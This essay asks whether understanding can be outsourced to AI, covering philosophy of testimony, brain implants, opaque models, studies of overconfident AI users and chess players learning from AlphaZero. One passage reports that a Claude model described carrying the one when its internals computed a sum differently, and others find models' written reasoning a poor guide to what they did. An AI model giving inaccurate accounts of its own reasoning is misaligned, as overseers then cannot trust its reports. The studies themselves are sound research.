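Someone who posts on X as "kache" wrote those words on 4 February 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started an education company, shared the post at the end of April and said he had been quoting it a lot (Karpathy, 2026). Far more people heard the line from him. The idea is probably older. AbuAlhaol (2026), in *The Understanding Advantage*, remembers Tony Bailetti, a teacher at Carleton University, saying in 2014 that a business can outsource tasks and thinking but never understanding. AbuAlhaol wrote this down only after the slogan was famous, but several people could easily have had the same idea.

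Karpathy used the line when an interviewer asked what is still worth learning deeply once intelligence is cheap. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) says he is becoming the bottleneck, because he has to know what to build, why it is worth building and how to direct the AI agents that build it. He thinks "you cannot be a good director if you do not understand". For example, one of his agents worked on an app that adds pictures of dishes to a restaurant menu. Customers signed in through Google and paid through Stripe, and the agent matched payments to accounts by email address. Anyone who used a different address for each could have paid and received nothing. Karpathy knew enough about software to insist on a permanent ID for each user.

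This is a good reason to understand software while agents make such mistakes. But Karpathy compares today's agents to interns, and sees no fundamental obstacle to them developing better judgement. His interviewer, Stephanie Zhan, ended by wondering whether AI would take care of the understanding too in a couple of years. Taken literally, the "cannot" in the slogan needs an argument that would still hold if agents stopped making mistakes.

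Skycak, in *You Can Only Outsource The Thinking You've Already Thought*, objects that understanding comes from thinking, so people who hand over the thinking don't get the understanding. In his view, they can safely hand over only thinking they have already done. A language model summarized Karpathy's own talk, for example, and he could easily check the summary because he already knew what he had said. But Skycak's claim is too strong as a general rule. William Harvey needed years to work out that the heart pumps blood round the body, and a schoolchild can follow the explanation in an afternoon. The child has to think, but can skip nearly all of the thinking Harvey did.

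### The argument from grasping

Philosophers were debating a version of the slogan long before it existed. They ask whether people can get understanding from testimony, which in philosophy means being told something by someone else. According to Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, the standard answer is no. The usual argument has four steps:

1. People can come to know something simply because a reliable person tells them.
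2. To understand it, they also have to grasp how it is connected to other things.
3. Grasping is something each person has to do for themselves.
4. So nobody can give another person understanding just by telling them something.

Consider a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure and has lost 15 kilograms since he started them. Lately he has felt dizzy when he stands up. He describes this to a diagnostic AI, which correctly tells him that his dose is now too high. If the AI is reliable and he has good reason to trust it, he knows what is wrong. But he can't say why the dizziness began this year, or whether a stomach bug would make it worse.

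Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, discusses a similar example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and the owner tells his young son so. The boy now knows the cause of the fire, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start one.

The philosopher Alison Hills gives the most useful account of what the boy and the dizzy man lack. She says that understanding why something is so involves abilities such as following an explanation, giving one, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. She calls these abilities together "cognitive control" and says they come from practice. If she is right, being told the answer can't be enough to give someone understanding.

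Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, rejects the argument. He points out that no one can believe something for another person either. Before the dizzy man can know that his dose is too high, he has to know what a dose is, work out what the AI means, and decide whether to trust it. If people could never get from others anything that takes effort of their own, they couldn't get knowledge from others either. This is a good objection to the third step as it stands. Defenders of the argument have to show that grasping differs from the work that goes into believing.

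The abilities Hills describes might account for the difference, but Hazlett has two replies. He says these abilities result from understanding and aren't part of it, so people can explain climate change because they already understand it. He also doubts that abilities always need practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to test a steak by comparing its feel with that of the muscle below the thumb. The muscle feels like rare meat when the thumb and index finger touch lightly, and like well-done meat when the thumb touches all four fingertips. Anyone who hears this can use it the first time they cook.

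The first reply changes little in the dizzy man's case. Whether the abilities are his understanding or only follow from it, he doesn't have them, and that is strong evidence that he doesn't understand. The second reply is more interesting, because Pépin's trick works only for people who can already compare how firm two things feel. Boyd makes the related point that some things are easy for everyone to understand, while others are easy only for people with the right background. Suppose the AI says, "Your dose is too high now that you've lost weight." A nurse would understand at once, because she already knows how weight, tablets and blood pressure are connected. The patient would learn the same fact but would still have to work out those connections.

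How much a machine can help someone understand in one sentence depends on how much they already understand. This is a problem for people who plan to let themselves forget most of what they know and ask for explanations when they need them, because they will need longer explanations of more things.

### What an explanation can pass on

Hazlett also thinks philosophers who give the standard answer have too simple a picture of testimony, in which a speaker states one thing and a hearer believes it. People explain things with comparisons and examples, and by asking and answering questions. Alfred Hitchcock is said to have explained suspense by comparing two scenes with a bomb under a table. The audience is surprised if the bomb goes off, but feels suspense if it doesn't.

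Someone who learns from an explanation still relies on the person who gave it, in three ways that Hazlett considers typical of testimony. They would stop accepting the explanation if that person turned out to be a fraud. They can refer anyone who asks for evidence to that person. And they can blame that person if the explanation is wrong.

A diagnostic AI could explain the dizziness by comparing the man's circulation to the plumbing in a house, where low water pressure affects the upstairs taps first. When he stands up, his head is like the upstairs taps. The tablets and the weight loss have both lowered his blood pressure, so for a moment too little blood reaches his brain. The AI could then ask him what a stomach bug would do. If he can work out that losing fluid would lower the pressure further, he has learned more than the fact he asked for. Understanding comes in degrees, and he now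 has some, even though he takes it on trust that losing weight lowers blood pressure and doesn't know why it does.

Even defenders of the standard answer would accept most of this. Linda Zagzebski, whom Boyd quotes, says that one person can give another understanding only indirectly, as when a good teacher recreates the conditions that produce it. She and Hazlett could agree about everything that happened in the conversation between the man and the AI, but they would disagree about whether the AI had passed on its understanding or only helped him reach his own.

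The slogan is therefore true in a narrow sense, because the man has to follow the explanation himself. But a machine can still give a person understanding if it explains its answers and the person is able and willing to follow.

Karpathy uses AI this way himself. He has language models turn the articles he reads into a personal wiki, then asks questions about it. He says he feels he gains insight whenever he sees the same information arranged differently. That feeling is weak evidence of understanding, because people can have it about explanations that are wrong. Hazlett adds that people often understand something without that feeling, as when they come home and see why a pillow is shredded because the dog is chewing on a scrap of it. Karpathy could learn more by trying to predict what a new article will say before he reads it.

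### An encyclopedia in the head

An implant might seem to save people the time and effort of following an explanation. In *Neuromedia, extended knowledge and understanding*, Lynch (2014) imagined a device that could do everything a smartphone does but was controlled by thought. Owners of this "neuromedia" could call up anything on Wikipedia as easily as they remember their own address.

In *How the 'internet of us' is failing us*, an interview with Abbany (2016), Lynch said that neuromedia would make life more convenient and help people coordinate in medicine, art or war. But he thought that our devices mostly supply separate facts and leave out "the hows and the whys". A historian knows what happened on which date and also sees how one event led to another. Lynch's book *The Internet of Us* starts by imagining that generations of people come to depend on neuromedia implants before all the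 implants crash (Olney, 2016, *In the Digital Age, We Know More but Understand Less*).

Lynch's contrast is out of date, if it was ever quite right. Wikipedia contains plenty of hows and whys, and an implant connected to a modern AI system could produce an explanation of almost anything. But Lynch is still right that having an explanation available is different from following it. With a medical textbook on his implant, the dizzy man could recall any sentence about blood pressure. If he caught a stomach bug and wondered about his tablets, the right paragraph might come to mind. But if he had never worked through the material, he could answer only the questions the textbook already answered, like the LOOK-UP program with its table of falling times.

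Pritchard (2018), in *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, imagines a device more closely integrated with the brain. When a person wonders how many moons Saturn has, the answer comes to them as if they had remembered it, and they may not know that they used a device. Pritchard accepts that this would be knowledge. In his view, people know something when they are right largely because of their own cognitive abilities, and a device that was integrated closely enough would be one of those abilities.

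Pritchard doesn't think this makes schools unnecessary, because he wants them to develop intellectual character, including traits such as open-mindedness and conscientiousness. He distinguishes these traits from mere skills and from faculties such as eyesight. An open-minded person has to want the truth, whereas a lawyer can argue brilliantly for a conclusion she doesn't care about. A person can also be too conscientious and fuss over trivial details, but eyesight can't be too reliable. It's fine to let a skill fade once it stops being useful, but a good thinker would never let open-mindedness fade. Pritchard argues that no device can have these traits on a person's behalf. He also wants schools to promote understanding, which he considers active, whereas people can acquire knowledge passively.

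Pritchard is probably right about character. The implant can supply facts about Saturn's moons once people wonder about them, but it can't do the wondering for them. His position on understanding is harder to defend. If retrieving a fact counts as the person's own work when the implant does it, then working out how one fact depends on another should count too. The activity that understanding requires would then take place in the implant, which Pritchard already accepts as part of the person's cognitive equipment. He could insist that the person has to grasp the connection consciously, but he would then have to explain why an unconscious process is good enough for knowledge.

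### Lotte and the historian

Some philosophers would object earlier in the argument, denying that people know what their devices hold. Pedersen and Bjerring discuss two examples of the problems with saying that people do know it in *Extended knowledge overextended?*. Åsa Wikforss imagines carrying a phone that holds all the facts about the Icelandic fishing industry. It would be strange to say that she therefore believes Iceland exported 252 billion krónur worth of marine products in 2011. Katalin Farkas imagines Lotte, who has a 37-volume history of Europe on her e-reader and trusts it completely. Most people would describe a historian who had mastered that material as learned, but they wouldn't describe Lotte that way.

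Pedersen and Bjerring call this problem cognitive bloat. The extended mind thesis seems to give people far too many beliefs, and it may turn novices into experts overnight. Pedersen and Bjerring think Wikforss's way of avoiding the problem may work for phones and laptops, but they argue that it fails for neuromedia. Lotte has to pick up her e-reader and search it, which a critic can point to as an obvious difference between her and someone who remembers. If she had the same history on a seamless implant, she would simply find that she knew the answer. Pedersen and Bjerring doubt that anyone who defines a belief by the job it does can avoid the bloat. They leave open whether that is a reason to give up the extended mind or just a surprising fact about life as a cyborg.

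The distinction between knowledge and understanding lets us accept that Lotte knows as many facts as the historian and still deny that she is an expert, because she can't say how the facts fit together. That works as long as the implant only stores text. But suppose it can also reason, and someone asks Lotte whether England would have broken with Rome if Henry VIII's first wife had given him a healthy son. A careful answer arrives in her mind, with reasons, and she can answer follow-up questions just as well. She passes every test that Hills could set. If we judge by ability alone, either Lotte understands English history or she and the implant understand it together.

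I​t would still matter which thoughts had come from the implant.

Pritchard asks who would be liable if a bug in an implant led its owner to make a costly miscalculation, and whether a witness who unknowingly repeated what the implant supplied would have misled the court. Lotte also can't double-check only the thoughts that came from her implant if she can't tell which ones they are, whereas someone who doubts a website can check it against another source.

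### Keeping at a problem

An implant could also make its owner less willing to persist with difficult intellectual goals, a worry Turner (2022) raises in *Neuromedia, cognitive offloading, and intellectual perseverance*. Turner uses "offloading" broadly to include handing over whole tasks, and thinks a moderate amount does no harm. Dependence becomes excessive as people use a device more often and for more kinds of task. A calculator is fairly safe because people use it occasionally and for one kind of task, whereas neuromedia would be available at every moment for almost everything.

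If Turner is right, understanding would suffer more than knowledge of facts. People often have to stay confused for a while before they see how something works, and a device that answers every question as soon as it occurs to them would give them little practice at that. But nobody has built such a device, and Turner offers the prediction as a risk to prepare for. One suggestion is that governments make manufacturers disclose such risks, as drug companies have to disclose side effects.

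Turner also describes a better outcome, in which the device frees people from menial intellectual work, so they persevere at things they care about more. The dizzy man might happily leave his blood pressure to the AI and spend the time learning to read Homer in Greek. This seems possible, but it depends on his goal. The implant can tell him what Homer wrote by translating it, so he has a reason to persevere only if he wants to be able to read the Greek himself.

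### When only the pair understands

A defender of delegation could accept that the AI can't grasp the explanation for the man, but reply that he isn't the one who needs to understand it. Chen and colleagues discuss a person who helps a chatbot with logic problems by prompting it to reason in steps. They distinguish the question of whether the chatbot understands the problems with this help from the question of whether the chatbot and the person understand them together, as a "distributed system". The dizzy man and his AI could be such a system. Together they can explain his dizziness and predict what a stomach bug would do, even if he has listened to none of the explanation.

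The man and the AI may understand his condition together, but only in the sense that a doctor and a patient who wasn't listening do. Hardwig's 99 physicists, who perhaps knew their result only as a group, make the idea of shared understanding attractive. Their result needed contributions from all of them, though, whereas the man only describes his symptoms and the AI does the rest.

In a famous thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives messages in Chinese, and follows a book of instructions to produce suitable replies. To people outside, the person seems to understand Chinese. Chen and colleagues use the case to ask what is missing from a system that merely looks up its answers. Some philosophers answered Searle that the person is only one part of the system and that the whole room understands. Searle replied that the person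 could memorise the book and do without the room, and still wouldn't understand any Chinese. With a seamless implant, the person wouldn't even need to memorise the book. Philosophers still disagree about whether the whole system understands Chinese, but Searle's critics can argue that it does without claiming that the person does.

If the man and the AI understand only as a pair, he still has a correct diagnosis, good reason to believe it, and an adviser that will answer any question he asks. But the adviser can help only if he asks. Suppose he gets a stomach bug on holiday and his dizziness becomes much worse. He doesn't connect the dizziness with his tablets, so he doesn't mention them to anyone or consult the AI. The pair could have worked out what was happening if he had told the AI about the bug, because the AI has the knowledge of blood pressure that he lacks.

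A better device, such as an implant that monitored his blood pressure and warned him without being asked, could keep him safe without his understanding anything. For his health, that may well be the best arrangement, and the slogan gives him no reason to prefer another.

Some philosophers, Chen and colleagues report, think he would still be missing something, because understanding requires an ability like conscious imagination. Someone may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, and then understand it much better on seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. If that view is right and the AI isn't conscious, the pair can have this kind of understanding only if the man does, and the slogan would be true however capable AI became. But this would show only that he was missing an experience, which he might not mind if the subject was his own blood pressure.

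He has a more practical reason to understand one part of it. How far to lower the dose is partly his decision, because a lower dose means less dizziness but may mean a higher risk of a stroke. The AI can estimate both, but it can't decide how much he minds being dizzy, which may depend on whether he lives alone or likes to work on ladders. Karpathy's remark about directors applies here. If he asked the AI to guess his choice, it might guess well, but to choose for himself he has to understand that the same tablets affect both risks. He doesn't need to know how the tablets work, and the AI could explain the trade-off in a couple of minutes.

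## Whether people can gain understanding from systems they cannot see into

The AI could explain the man's dizziness because people had already worked out how blood pressure behaves. Scientists often want help with things nobody understands yet, and many of the models they use return a prediction with no explanation. These models are usually opaque, meaning their users cannot follow or check the steps from input to output. It is not obvious how anyone could learn more from such a model than the prediction itself.

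### Calculations too long to follow

Philosophers first discussed this problem in relation to computer simulations, programs that work out step by step how a mathematical model would behave. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if they don't know everything about it that is relevant to whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of this. A calculator is opaque to most of its users only in the weaker sense, since they could learn how it works and check 1,237 × 456 by hand, but a large simulation takes more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime.

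A person could once go through every step from a theory to its predictions. Humphreys dates the change to the mid-1940s, when scientists first used electronic computers to run Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an answer from many random trials. Between them, Hardwig's 99 physicists could defend every piece of their work, but no group of people could do the same for most simulations.

Even seeing every step a system takes might not help people much. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that recorded the movement of every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in it without already having those concepts.

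Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) reports that Humphreys realised about thirty years ago that neural networks would raise the same questions as the simulations physicists had used without being able to follow them. Like those simulations, a network could still be useful even if people couldn't follow it. Schliesser thinks skilled people will still have to check what AI produces, and points out that any machines built to check it would be opaque too.

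### What coins on a checkerboard can explain

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding. She begins with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971 to study why neighbourhoods are segregated. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind.

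People can learn from Schelling's model without following each coin or knowing whether he used a board or a computer. The model explains how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences alone. It doesn't show that any real city became segregated this way, because institutional racism might have been the whole cause. Researchers didn't test the model against real populations until about twenty years later, when they found limited evidence that such preferences play a part. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the real thing "link uncertainty".

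Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the weights of the connections between them, often millions of weights. One network finds skin cancer in photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand which moles need attention.

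The second, Deep Patient, learned from the records of over 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. That suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions, not disease. The third guesses from photographs on dating sites whether someone is gay, and its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But it also picked up grooming and the way people pose, which have nothing to do with hormones. The three are equally opaque, yet people can learn very different amounts from them, so Sullivan concludes that how much people can learn depends on the evidence for the link.

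The skin cancer network is her most favourable case, but in 2018 members of the Stanford group behind it reported that their algorithm was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure the moles that worry them. The finding didn't weaken the evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, but that evidence couldn't show that the network was relying on the mole's appearance.

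Sullivan has a partial answer. She requires people to know in general terms what a network relies on, and recommends saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Such a map might well have revealed the ruler. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she accepts that people need to know more about a model's inner workings when its mistakes would do more harm. She is right that nobody has to know every weight, but some evidence for the link must come from examining the network.

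It is also unclear how much of the understanding comes from the network. Dermatologists knew that appearance mattered before they used it. The network's own contribution would be a visual pattern that no dermatologist had noticed, which at first would only be something to investigate. Sullivan says much the same about Deep Patient, whose correlations give researchers hypotheses to test. An opaque model can therefore lead people to understanding, but they still have to do the research that explains its patterns.

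### Understanding as skill

*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) argues that AI can also help people understand more without giving them a new explanation. On this account, someone has "pragmatic understanding" of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it reliably for their own purposes and deserve credit for acquiring those skills. A pianist has this understanding of the piano, and a geneticist may have it of fruit flies.

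Stuart distinguishes skills from mere abilities. Good eyesight is an ability, and people with 20/20 vision don't understand more than people with 20/30 vision, whereas finding a tumour in an X-ray is a skill, because radiologists learn it through deliberate practice and control how they use it. By this standard AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, understands nothing, because it can't take responsibility for what it does. But scientists who learn to use it well gain understanding, first of what they can do with the program and then, indirectly, of proteins. Stuart also allows that a laboratory can collectively have some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, made up of the program's abilities and the scientists' skills.

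This benefit is real. Biologists who can get a likely structure in minutes will try experiments they would never have started otherwise, and may learn a lot from them. Stuart also argues that people need skills to grasp any explanation, so new skills could make new explanations possible later. However, "indirectly" is a vague word here, because there can be a large gap between skill and understanding, as when someone becomes very skilled with a calculator and learns almost nothing about multiplication.

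One way to test how much a laboratory's scientists have learned about proteins is to ask them what would happen if one amino acid were different. They can't rely on AlphaFold 2 for the answer, because its developers warned that they hadn't validated it for predicting the effects of mutations. Knowing about that limit is an important part of the skill, and a scientist who doesn't know about it may treat the program's answer as their own insight into proteins. Stuart offers a stricter version of the account, in which people must also correctly recognise that they have the skills. AI users may not often meet that requirement.

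### Three ways to overrate what one understands

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more but understand less. Their 2024 paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describes three illusions.

People have an illusion of explanatory depth when they believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. They easily mistake knowledge they have access to for their own knowledge. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, although nobody had explained it to them. A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may similarly feel that they understand it, even though the model could be relying on something like the ruler.

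The illusion of exploratory breadth affects a whole field. Researchers prefer questions that their tools make easy to answer, and may come to believe that these are the only questions. When psychologists moved their studies online, they began to rely more on asking people about their behaviour and less on observing it. Messeri and Crockett expect that researchers who use AI will similarly favour questions with numerical answers.

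An AI tool's training data and its makers' choices give it a point of view. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that it has none, or that it represents every point of view. The skin cancer network, for instance, learned mainly from pictures of white skin and is unreliable on other skin. Anyone who assumed that machines are neutral would have had less reason to check for this.

Messeri and Crockett don't want scientists to give up AI, and think it carries less risk when people use it for work they could do themselves. They also don't claim that these illusions began with AI. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) reports 2,301 simulations of scientific communities in which the simulated scientists consistently overrated their theories, even when they learned nothing from one another, and overrated them more as the problems became more complex. By Sullivan's standard, this shows only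 how real scientists could come to overrate their theories, but it suggests that people who never use AI may do so too.

### Testing whether AI users overrate themselves

Aslanov (2025) presented the most direct test, an experiment on explanatory depth in which 102 university students explained things such as how a zipper works. One group asked a chatbot, which gave answers prepared in advance. A second group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a third got no help. The students predicted how well they could explain each thing, wrote their explanations, and then rated them. In the full report, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, ratings fell furthest below predictions in the chatbot group, whose explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who read the texts. Because both groups got identical information, the difference must come from how they got it. Perhaps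 asking a question and getting an instant answer feels like working something out, or people read a chatbot's answers less carefully.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four kinds of chatbot in a study of 85 people. Those who used an ordinary chatbot learned the least but still felt they understood a lot. People whose chatbot gave hints learned the most. Only about 20 people used each kind, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

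People also misjudge the work they do with AI. In a study led by Aalto University, 246 people used AI on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that they got about 13 right but thought they had got about 17. They scored three points higher than a comparison population, so the AI did help. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. These results are about scores, though, and people can overestimate their scores without overestimating how well they understand why the answers are right.

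In a larger study, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would get right in a final test. Those who had practised with an ordinary AI assistant underestimated their scores by about half a question, and those who had practised without AI underestimated theirs by almost one. The differences between the groups could easily have been due to chance. So using AI doesn't always make people overconfident. The zipper experiment is still good evidence that it can, because everyone who got help got the same text.

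### Opening the model to see what it has learned

One way to learn from an opaque system is to look inside it. Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the inner workings of trained networks, a field called interpretability, has proposed using AI as a microscope. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in a 2019 essay on Olah's views. Researchers would train a network to predict something, then examine its inner workings to find out what it had learned. People would use that knowledge to make decisions themselves, rather than letting the network decide or act. The proposal appealed to Hubinger partly for safety, since a network that never acts has fewer ways to do harm. It also suits Engelbart's aim, because it would increase people's own understanding.

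Mathematicians have found a new theorem with the help of a neural network. A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string, and mathematicians describe each one with a set of numbers. Some come from the geometry of the space around the knot, and others, including one called the signature, come from algebra. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind and the mathematicians Marc Lackenby and András Juhász trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric numbers. It did far better than chance, which suggested an undiscovered relation between the two.

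The team then measured how sensitive the network was to each of its inputs and found that three mattered much more than the rest. Lackenby and Juhász combined these three into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and guessed that it was roughly twice the signature. Their first precise version fitted several large collections of knots but turned out to be false. After bringing in another geometric number, they proved that

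|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³

where σ is the signature, *vol* is the volume of the space around the knot, *inj* measures how narrow that space gets, and *c* is a constant. The network showed them where to look, and they found the relation and the reason for it. The proof also removed all link uncertainty, which no amount of looking inside a network could do for a claim about disease.

The method worked partly because the network's inputs were a short list of numbers that mathematicians already had names for. A network that looks at photographs starts from pixels, and may learn things people have no words for. The tools for examining such networks can also mislead. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, and some popular kinds of saliency map hardly changed. Those maps can't have been showing what the network had learned, so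 they are a weaker safeguard against networks that rely on rulers in photographs.

Reading the reasoning that a language model writes out seems to be a poor substitute for examining the model's internals. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people which steps in such a text had depended on which others. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when most of them agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) found that people who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning did no better on logic problems than people who saw only its answers.

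Looking inside a model can give a different picture of its reasoning from the one in its text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers said their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Like most interpretability research so far, the work revealed something about the model rather than about its subject matter, in this case addition.

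A better view of a system's inner workings doesn't necessarily protect people from the illusion of depth either. *PatchLens* (2026) tested a tool that lets beginners experiment on the inner workings of a language model. Its users answered 57% of questions about those workings correctly, compared with 67% for users of a rival tool, but rated their own understanding about as highly. Beginners' confidence may be a poor guide to which tool teaches them more, but the differences in both scores and self-ratings could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that either tool is worse.

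Hubinger reported that Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become clearer and more like ours. Beyond human ability, Olah thought the concepts might become increasingly alien. Chess players have learned some new concepts from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any of them, but they could test those concepts on a board.

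## What people have learned from systems that outperform them

Chess programs had been beating the best human players for twenty years when DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, and some of its moves broke principles that strong players had taught for generations. Players who studied its games picked up a few habits, such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took a more systematic approach, searching the program's neural network for ideas that seemed to be missing from human games and teaching some of them to four grandmasters.

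### Turning AlphaZero's network into puzzles

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, as boldness did in Carter and Nielsen's font tool.

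To find such a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. If an idea lay behind the choice, the preferred line should contain more of it. They therefore looked for a vector *v* such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where *z⁺* is the network's list of numbers for a position in the preferred line and *z⁻* is the list for the matching position in a rejected one. (When the point of a plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size. That usually sets most entries to zero and leaves out whatever the concept doesn't need.

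Most of the vectors the researchers found were useless for teaching. To test each one, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, with random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This step eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games, and again from its activity on human games. They kept only the vectors they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder and left about 17 of every thousand candidates.

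The second filter is a reasonable test of novelty, but it may count an idea as new when a grandmaster has thought of it and never had the chance to play it. It also doesn't show what the idea is. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, so they taught with examples.

### What the grandmasters learned

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved puzzles in which the correct answer was AlphaZero's move. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

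| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores varied so much between concepts that the standard error should be at least 0.3, treating each concept as one observation. The gain is probably real, but less certain than they suggest.

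The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is also unclear. Seeing a dozen strange moves may have prompted them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think players this experienced would be less susceptible. They had checked that an early version of AlphaZero learned more from the concept than from random positions, but they ran no such comparison with the grandmasters. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right because it had only four participants.

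The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, the natural move is to put White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5, where Black can drive it back to e3 by advancing a pawn to h6. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

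The grandmaster who tried this puzzle chose e3. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn would spoil one of Black's plans and give White something to attack. This explanation answers a what-if question. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster got two out of four right, up from none.

Some of the teaching failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space above material, but rejected a similar idea in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they had unlimited time, or if they could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. The second change seems promising because players could then ask their own what-if questions.

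### Whether Go players copy or understand

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has reached a rating of 3,900 on the usual scale, while AlphaGo Zero, the successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves became associated with better play.

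*Computers and chess masters* describes two related studies. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available. It then rose by two percentage points in less than two years before levelling off. Younger players gained much more than older ones. In the other study, Korean professionals whose army service kept them from using such programs did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This difference makes it much more likely that the programs caused the gains.

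Professionals can't consult a program during a game, so these results measure unassisted ability. But a player can memorise a good move without knowing why it is good. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying them. The increase in novelty doesn't rule this out, because a move counts as new the first time a human plays it in a recorded game, even if a program recommended it to the player beforehand.

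Copying probably doesn't explain all of the players' improvement. According to the essayist Henrik Karlsson, Shin and colleagues calculated that players could have memorised the moves behind about 40% of it. The other 60% came from better moves that differed from the program's choice. Memorisation alone wouldn't explain those moves, so at least some players seem to have learned something more general.

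In an experiment with 1,155 people, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*) separated copying from learning more cleanly. Participants made ten moves through a network of links that gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in groups without machines discovered this strategy. A learning program found it within five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

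In the other groups, three machine players joined only the first of five generations. Later participants each chose a player from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves, then solved new networks by themselves. In nine of 15 such groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. Every network was different, so they must have learned a general rule.

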